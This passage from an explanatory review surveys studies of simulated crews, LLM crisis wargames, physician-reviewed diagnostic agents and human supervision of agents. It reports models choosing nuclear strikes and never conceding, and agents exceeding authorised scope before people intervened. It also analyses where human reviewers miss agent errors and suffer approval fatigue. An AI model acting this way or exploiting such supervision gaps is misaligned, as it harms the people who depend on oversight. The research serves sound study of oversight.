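To prevent this drift, the researchers added a moderator agent. After each round, it checks whether each agent's statements fit its assigned role, the historical record and the stage of the accident. If they don't, it sends that agent a private note to correct its course in the next round. The other agents never see the note, but the message that prompted it stays in the shared conversation.

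At Three Mile Island, the intervention rate was 18.1% for premature escalation, 22.5% for rational override and 8.9% for authority inversion. At Chernobyl, the rates were 1.8%, 13.9% and 7.9%. Xiao and colleagues describe the 22.5% as a share of all the moderator's interventions, but the three rates for Three Mile Island add up to only 49.5%. If they are shares of the agents' turns instead, the moderator may have corrected almost half of what the crew said. That would be much more intervention than their term "targeted correction mechanism" suggests.

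The moderator's effect on role adherence is unknown, because the moderator was active in all 50 main runs and the paper gives no figures for the pilots without it.

This also makes the simulation's historical accuracy hard to judge. In the Three Mile Island runs that met every historical criterion, the crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to identify the right response, close to the real 138. But the moderator corrected agents that identified it early, and the news from the plant arrived on the historical schedule. Suppression of dissent was 100% in every valid run of both accidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the agents' interaction, since no prompt told an agent to suppress its own objections. However, the prompts described how agents respond to authority, and the moderator corrected junior agents that spoke up too forcefully.

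Ten of 23 valid Three Mile Island runs and 10 of 19 valid Chernobyl runs met all the criteria. Every failure came from the score for incorrect procedures, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers attribute these failures to the model that calculated the score, not to the simulated crews.

The moderator automates the steering a person would otherwise do. If it works as intended, it improves role adherence by making the crew's decisions worse.

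### National security experts and simulated advisers

TEAM-SimHRA compares its agents with two historical crews. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger comparison group of 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research. They worked in 48 teams, playing advisers to the US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait.

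The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended how an American carrier group should respond to many small Chinese militia vessels, and whether it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response to China's reaction. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

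GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately from the people. In each simulated game, a single model wrote the discussion among six advisers and then chose the team's actions, so the results may not apply to systems in which each adviser is a separate agent.

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts.

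Such a count can mislead because it treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, although one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have put more weight on protecting service members, which came first on the list, and so followed its instructions in a way that could start a war.

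The simulated teams also responded differently from human teams to their own earlier choices. Among teams that began with de-escalation, 65% of human teams chose aggressive actions in the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are likely to be real.

### Advisers who never argue

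The discussions were less realistic than the choices. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Disagreement is one way for a group of advisers to stop a bad idea, so the simulated group might fail to stop one even if each adviser sounded like a national security official.

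In another test, describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices in either move. At least one of these descriptions must therefore have had little influence. A judge that checked only whether the players talked like presidential advisers would have missed this failure, because it was in their choices.

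Newer models may follow such descriptions better, since all three in this study are several generations old. The method may matter too. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* by Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), each agent had its own description and made its own choices, and the descriptions had a large effect.

That study used a simple game rather than a crisis. Players looked for food at one of nine locations, and locations further forward offered more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. When playing alone, agents described as risk-averse chose an average location of 3.1, neutral agents 4.5 and risk-seeking agents 7.2.

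The players then worked in pairs, and each pair ended up midway between its members' choices. The researchers compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game. In both groups, partners moved towards each other, so comparing averages would suggest that the agents compromised much as people do.

In human pairs, the bolder partner compromised more, but in agent pairs the more cautious one did. People also adjusted to what their partner had just done, while Okada and colleagues detected no such response among the agents. If the same thing happened in a crisis simulation, agents playing a cautious official and a bold one could settle on a riskier plan than the people they represent would, even if both stayed in character. The study tested only one model in a food-gathering game, so it is weak evidence that this would happen.

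### Models as leaders of nuclear powers

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied crises in which models made all the decisions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in all.

On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so leaders could bluff. Actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and the other side could not tell that it was unintended.

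In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its choices more extreme.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

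### Aggression that fits the briefing

Some of this aggression came from the instructions. Payne described one of the two leaders to the models as unpredictable, and in one scenario told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The models used these details to justify their choices. Claude reasoned that its role as the aggressor required it to press its advantage, and Gemini cited its leader's reputation for defying the established order.

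Leaders who reason this way are playing their roles as written. A system that corrects drift by comparing their messages with their role descriptions might not flag a nuclear strike, and might even flag a sudden offer of peace as drift.

The instructions can't fully explain the aggression, because the models responded to them differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting its forces on alert. When Claude faced Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis escalated to threats of full-scale nuclear attack. Replaying the games with neutral descriptions of the leaders would show how much of the aggression came from the roles and how much from the models.

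Deadlines also seemed to affect escalation. Payne rated the severity of each action on a scale up to 1,000, but the models did not see these ratings. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most extreme action per game had a median rating of 175, well below the use of nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain. However, he notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

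### Winning the game and deciding well

Task success and decision quality can conflict, as they did in GPT-5.2's defeats. Its restraint counted as failure because it lost territory and status, but a real government might prefer losing a disputed territory to starting a nuclear war. Claude won all six of its games that had no deadline, largely by escalating further than its opponents would, so ranking models by wins favours behaviour that few people would want in a real crisis.

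Careful reasoning within the role did not guarantee a safe decision either. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on military targets only, intending to avoid a wider war. An accident then turned the order into full-scale nuclear war. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so a plan that was safe only if nothing went wrong was a bad plan, even with carefully chosen targets.

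These results don't show that human players would have been more restrained. Payne contrasts the models with the human record since 1945, in which no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. But leaders in a crisis know that real cities are at stake, while people playing a game might also use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. Payne also suggests that the human taboo may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

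Earlier comparisons are inconclusive. The study by Lamparth and colleagues had mixed results, although Payne summarises it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. With longer simulated discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' overall level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a history of American wargames in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Those computer models were not language models, so they may have escalated for different reasons.

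Researchers could give human players the same briefings, deadlines and rules for winning that Payne gave the models, to separate the effects of the models from those of the game. This would also be a direct way to calibrate the simulation against human reasoning, which Payne argues is necessary for simulations like his to be useful for studying strategy.

### People and agents in one emergency team

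In a real emergency, models are more likely to work with people than to replace all of them. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of organising the response to a simulated chemical spill in a city, ranging from no agents to no human involvement after the initial goal was set.

The full team had three people and five agents. The people served as incident commander, chemical specialist and logistics officer. The agents combined incoming reports, predicted how the spill would spread, planned the use of resources, criticised plans and communicated with the people. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each arrangement.

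| Arrangement | Casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources misallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% |
| Agents only | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% |
| Agents plan, commander accepts or rejects | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% |
| Full collaboration | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% |

The agents were fastest on their own but had the most casualties. An agent can perform badly without leaving its role, for example if a logistics agent sends a team to the wrong place. Nobody measured role adherence, so the results cannot show whether any agent left its role.

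The accept-or-reject arrangement saved more lives than either group working alone, but it gave the commander little to base a decision on. In one case, the agents correctly detected a second explosion and spent four minutes writing a 25-step plan. The commander, who was busy and lacked context, rejected it, and an urgently needed response stalled for eight minutes. Marta's veto of her hotel booking, by contrast, prevented a bad decision.

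With full collaboration, people could question the agents' reasoning, reassign tasks or take over tasks themselves. When the same explosion occurred, the logistics officer moved two teams to the new site without waiting for a finished plan, while the specialist and an agent assessed the danger.

### How far to trust the emergency results

There is reason to doubt the size of the improvement, because the people working without agents had only spreadsheets, static maps and a chat room, whereas the full team had a live shared display of the emergency. When the researchers replaced this display with a chat log but kept both people and agents, casualties rose from 31.5 to 142.8. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better tools for sharing information. A fairer comparison would have given the people-only team the display too.

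The study recruited only six people. Melih and colleagues say the participants had expertise in fields such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics, but do not give their qualifications or years of experience, so it is unclear whether they were experts in the sense that Lamparth's participants were.

Six people would also have had a lot of practice with the simulation. Twenty runs of each arrangement involving people would mean about 23 hour-long runs per person, even if only the commander took part in the accept-or-reject runs. The paper does not give the order of the arrangements. If full collaboration came last, some of its advantage could be due to experience.

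The paper is a preprint that reports no tests of statistical significance and still labels one of its figures a placeholder. Its results are weak evidence until another group repeats the experiment.

The researchers also planned to count how often people in the full team overrode the system by reassigning tasks or taking them over. This count would have been the study's most direct measure of human steering, but the published results do not include it.

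## Medical interviews under a physician's review

In the chemical-spill exercise, a commander who could only accept or reject a finished plan had too little context to judge it. Google has tested a fuller kind of review in medicine. An agent interviews a patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but it must not give the patient medical advice itself. A physician then reads the interview, edits the draft and decides whether to send it to the patient. The test therefore covered role adherence, decision quality and human review in the same consultations.

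### How the work is divided

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for diagnostic conversations, into guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE). g-AMIE consists of three agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The dialogue agent takes the patient's history and then asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will see the transcript. It is not allowed to give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test or lifestyle change.

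Worried patients often ask for advice, and a model trained to be helpful may give it. A guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, making at most three attempts. To test this check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE consultations. The students agreed with each other 80% of the time, while the guardrail's model matched the final labels 96% of the time. The 96% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had tuned the model's prompt on the same consultations and took the final labels from the two students who agreed most.

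After the interview, the third agent writes a medical note containing the patient's account, any measurements, a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the note and the message beside the full transcript. She can edit both before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

### Sixty cases with patient actors

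The researchers tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with a physician with only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who are not physicians and often work under a physician's supervision. The human interviewers had the same restriction as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. The researchers told the actors to raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis, which put some pressure on the interviewers to leave their role.

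More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes, and independent physicians rated the results. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that none of the actors, reviewers or raters knew who had conducted an interview. However, g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the others, and their length may have revealed which interviews it had conducted.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
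|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated as free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained such advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Average share of warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Average share of the recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message sent to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

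A model judge produced the figures for diagnoses and plans. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, as g-AMIE did, so it may have favoured g-AMIE's way of writing. This is less of a concern because the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans higher overall. But everyone's plans were weak, and even g-AMIE's included well under half of the steps in the answer key.

### Keeping to a restricted role

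In the echoing experiments, agents playing doctors and patients took on each other's roles less often than agents playing buyers and sellers did. The restriction on g-AMIE is a stricter test of role stability, because an interviewer can break it while still sounding like a clinician.

When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. In another interview, it suggested keeping a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which is closer to advice. Only one evaluator judged each interview, and other evaluators could easily have found four or nine interviews that did not count as free of advice, instead of six.

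The physicians left their assigned role more often than the agent did. At the end of an interview with a pregnant patient, one physician ordered blood work and told her it was important to adjust the dose of her epilepsy medicine, though the reviewing physician had not yet seen the case. This may have been sound medicine, but it went outside the assigned role.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that physicians are used to giving advice, are trained to link questions to diagnoses, and had not been trained for this restriction. The physicians' lapses therefore resemble those of models that fall back into the role of helpful assistant, and show that people do not automatically keep to a role either. Stutz and Harris warn against treating the comparison as a measure of clinicians' ability, since the workflow was designed for an AI system.

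The reviewing physician could not have corrected g-AMIE's conduct during the interview, because she saw the transcript only afterwards. Its adherence must have come from its instructions, the guardrail agent or both. The prospect of review may have helped indirectly by giving g-AMIE a polite way to put off a question. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to test g-AMIE once without the guardrail agent and once without a physician waiting to answer.

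### What the physicians changed

The reviewers judged that 50% of the plans from g-AMIE's interviews and 45% of its messages to patients needed a clinically significant change. They often added advice to seek more urgent care, or cut text that they found too long. They also removed details that g-AMIE had made up or misremembered. Such details appeared in 12.5% of its notes, about the same rate as for the human interviewers. In one such error, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

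Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected made-up details, but the independent physicians did not find the edited notes better overall. The reported percentages imply that the edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. Edits to the plans tended to improve follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests.

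The same reviewers improved the physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and the other clinicians' in 10. Part of the difference from g-AMIE may be regression towards the mean, since its diagnoses started out better and had less room to improve. The reviewers also had no special training in the task. Some edited the notes with billing or other clinicians in mind, while the raters may have imagined a different purpose.

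A reviewer's approval did not always mean the decision was good. Reviewers sent the message in 56 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, but the independent physicians considered the decision appropriate in only half. In another 43%, they thought the message had not been edited appropriately.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study rather than a parallel group, so some of the saving may reflect differences between the studies. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than those of human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were long. When interviewed afterward, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

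### Questions nobody asked

A reviewer can rewrite a plan but can't change the interview. If g-AMIE never asked about a symptom, the transcript contains no answer, and she has to notice the gap herself. On average, g-AMIE missed about a third of the warning signs listed for each case. But even a good clinician would not ask about all of them, and the independent physicians thought g-AMIE had gathered too little information for a decision in only 6.7% of cases.

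When something was missing, the reviewer's only formal option was to request a follow-up consultation. Reviewers told the researchers that they wanted to call patients directly, order tests or arrange emergency care. They oversaw the final decision but could not steer the interview or get more facts from the patient. Letting the physician ask one more question might have improved the results more than the editing did, but the study did not test this.

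### Real patients and live supervisors

In a Boston study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. One of seven supervising physicians watched each chat through a shared screen and could intervene during the conversation.

The supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if:

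- they feared that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress;
- they saw a potential for clinical harm; or
- the patient asked to stop.

The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. In three, they made remarks to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was in the future.

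Two of these remarks dealt with gaps in safety information and one with a factual mistake; none put AMIE back in its role. The study did not test g-AMIE's restriction, because this version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor. The low number of interventions is therefore not evidence that an interviewer can refrain from giving real patients a diagnosis.

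The 100 chats without a stop are good evidence that serious problems were not common in this group, but they would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The researchers had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The 100 do not include two further patients whose concerns differed from the reason recorded for their visit and turned out during the chat to be among those excluded. The patients knew that someone was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE or try to provoke it.

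Afterwards, each patient was due to see a different physician, who could question and examine them as usual. This physician could make up for a poor interview, which g-AMIE's reviewers could not easily do. The appointment was also a useful backup when the physician had not read what AMIE sent. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, physicians said they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary beforehand.

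AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases where the patient attended the appointment, and ranked it first in 56%. Independent raters found its plans about as safe and appropriate as the physicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's plans stayed in the research records, so these ratings do not show what would have happened if patients had followed them.

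Google has announced a larger trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes a randomised comparison between AI in virtual care and standard clinical practice, subject to ethics approval. The trial could show whether the AI is useful, but it would not isolate the value of a physician's review unless patients were also assigned to different levels of review.

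### Reviewing fewer cases, or none

Both AMIE studies kept a physician involved, so neither measured what happens to patients without one. The nearest comparison is between g-AMIE's notes before and after editing. Judging by the ratings alone, leaving out the edits would have lowered diagnostic quality only slightly and might have improved it. But patients would have received the made-up details that reviewers removed and the four messages that reviewers withheld.

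A pilot programme in Utah has a plan for reducing review in stages. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses an AI system there to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled substances.

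According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a physician in the first phase reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals go to a pharmacy. In the second phase, physicians check the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) instead says that these limits apply to each group of medicines, which would mean far more review. It adds that after these phases the system will work on its own and call a clinician only when its rules require it.

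The published results for the first five months come from the first phase, when a physician still reviewed every request. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.

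That amounts to about 65 of every 1,000 requests (9% of 72%). The system's own rules had not referred these cases to a physician, so the rules could not have replaced the review. If physicians had checked a random tenth of the recommended renewals, they would have seen only six or seven of the 65. Sampling can show roughly how often the system goes wrong, but it does not protect patients outside the sample. Checking every case afterwards would find more problems, but by then some patients would already have the medicine.

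These are disagreements rather than injuries, and the additional information might have confirmed many of the renewals. After receiving Doctronic's first two monthly reports, the state's policy office said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". But the risk ratings came from the company, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

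Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, a much smaller share than the 72% it had earlier recommended for renewal. Doctronic also claims 97% agreement with physicians, rather than 91%. The figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, and none of them measures what happened to patients whose renewals no physician had checked.

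Even a reliable result from full review may not hold if the system changes. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns that a company may alter an AI tool after approval without the same scrutiny. After 50 patients in the Boston study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for routine technical reasons. They expected minimal loss of performance, and a physician still watched every chat.

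## What human supervisors notice and miss

The physicians who reviewed AMIE's interviews could read every word. People who supervise other agents often see much less, perhaps only a summary of the steps, a request for approval or the finished work. Marta was reading along, so she noticed that her agent had begun to speak for the hotel. A supervisor's value therefore depends on how many of an agent's slips she notices and whether she notices them in time.

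### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of leaving its role on each turn. Its chance of slipping at least once in eight turns is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. A supervisor who catches and corrects 80% of slips reduces the risk of an uncorrected slip to 1% per turn and about 8% over eight turns. A supervisor who catches only 20% reduces the eight-turn risk to about 28%, only slightly below the 34% risk with no supervisor.

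In general, if *s* is the chance of a slip per turn, *c* the share that the supervisor catches and *n* the number of turns, the chance of at least one uncorrected slip is:

1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

| Share of slips caught | Uncorrected slip within 8 turns | Uncorrected slip within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 64% |
| 20% | 28% | 56% |
| 40% | 22% | 46% |
| 80% | 8% | 18% |

These numbers are illustrative and rest on three assumptions: the risk is 5% on every turn, whatever happened before; the supervisor is equally likely to catch every slip; and a correction works completely. But in Fraile Navarro's experiments, the user's objection often failed to bring Paul back.

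Real errors are probably not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a coding agent running on GPT-4, now an old model. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that drop, since they cause both the first failure and later ones. If one error does make the next more likely, the chance of a first error stays the same, but each error the supervisor misses does more damage.

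Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run can go wrong and still recover. On each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing the error, about 60% survive.

The supervisor also has to act before the slip has consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or intervenes after the consequential change. In 2026, AI companies reported that agents being tested had exceeded their authorised scope before people intervened.

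### Reviewing a browsing agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. The display listed every step, with summaries and screenshots. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

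The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between formats, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty.

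People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent that sounds like a careful buyer could reassure its supervisor in the same way while accepting a bad price. However, no participant had to judge whether an agent was staying in its role, so the rate at which they caught errors may not apply to role drift.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full display and compared it with the standard one. Each person judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one. The counts in the first two rows below are inferred from the paper's averages, because the paper does not report them.

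| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display therefore did not help people find any more errors. Accuracy rose only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the standard display. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to this confidence, since a requirement got one whenever the agent had recorded it as completed.

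### Programmers who missed silent defects

Wang and colleagues also summarise a larger experiment from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent wrote the code directly into the file, and the person could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples or question the agent.

Two of the six programs were correct. Two had a visible failure, with a failed automatic check and a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed the check but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

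People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident about the programs they had repaired, so a manager who asked how sure they were would have learned very little about whether they had fixed the defect.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. Hindsight may partly explain the difference, because someone who has just found a bug has good reason to think they checked thoroughly. People also took longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 on the others), but the longer time includes repairing the code.

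Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which contradicts the assumption that a supervisor is equally likely to catch every slip.

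Typing was a poor measure of attention. People who caught a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A company that judged its supervisors by their activity could therefore reward those who miss defects. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

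### Whether a visible failure restores attention

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that people are more careful after a visible failure, but the effect seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between.

The second group contained only six people. The two groups' successes add up to 13 of 35, but elsewhere the paper reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. If the extra success belongs to the second group, that group's success rate would double.

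Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, the researchers showed people how their programs had really performed, including any hidden faults. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Companies could test the effect cheaply by planting a few known errors in the work that supervisors review, then telling them which ones they missed.

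### Errors that surface late

Supervisors who see only the finished work have another disadvantage, because errors tend to begin long before they show. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors typically began less than a fifth of the way through a run, and the gap before they surfaced was typically two thirds of the run's length.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record, such as a search result or another agent's message, contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. Even when an agent or a tool flagged the error, the response never completely removed the mistaken belief or plan. Agents often changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

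The annotator, the model Claude, judged that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs, and that an independent model reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. No person took part in any of the runs. Both figures are guesses about what each kind of supervisor could have done, and they don't measure how often a real one would have succeeded.

The annotator also labelled 7 of the 95 runs as having an agent that disobeyed its role. Most runs received several labels, so role drift may not have caused those seven failures.

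### How much work a person has to review

If people can't check everything, someone has to decide which cases they see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much review a system needs, and tests it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It then gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a chosen level of confidence went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician.

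Let *a* be the share of automatically accepted verdicts that are right, *h* the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right, and *r* the share of cases that go to review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *h*

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong.

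The target was also modest, since almost a quarter of the results could still be wrong. To reach it, clinicians would have to review about a third of the cases for a gain of three or four percentage points. Part of this workload comes from a safety margin, because the method requires a cautious estimate of reliability, not just the average, to reach the target.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed how often the clinicians would be right and did not measure it, although the result depends heavily on that figure. Suppose 30 of 100 cases go to review and the agent is right in 75% of the other 70. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, overall reliability is 79.5%. It falls to 76.5%, barely above the target, if the clinician is right 80% of the time, and to 73.5% at 70%. The clinician also receives the cases in which the agent was least confident, which are probably harder than average. The method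 can report the lowest clinician success rate that would still meet the target, and a hospital could test its own reviewers against that number.

Companies that already use agents seem to involve people frequently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that 68% of 86 deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

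Short runs give errors less time to spread but don't prevent them. With a 5% risk per step, the chance of at least one error in ten steps is about 40%. The survey describes practice in 2025 and does not show how many errors the human evaluators caught. Some of their evaluation may have involved judging a system's quality during development rather than checking its daily work.

### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

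Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will get worse with use.

A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging each action the agent proposes. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Eventually she develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention to what she approves.

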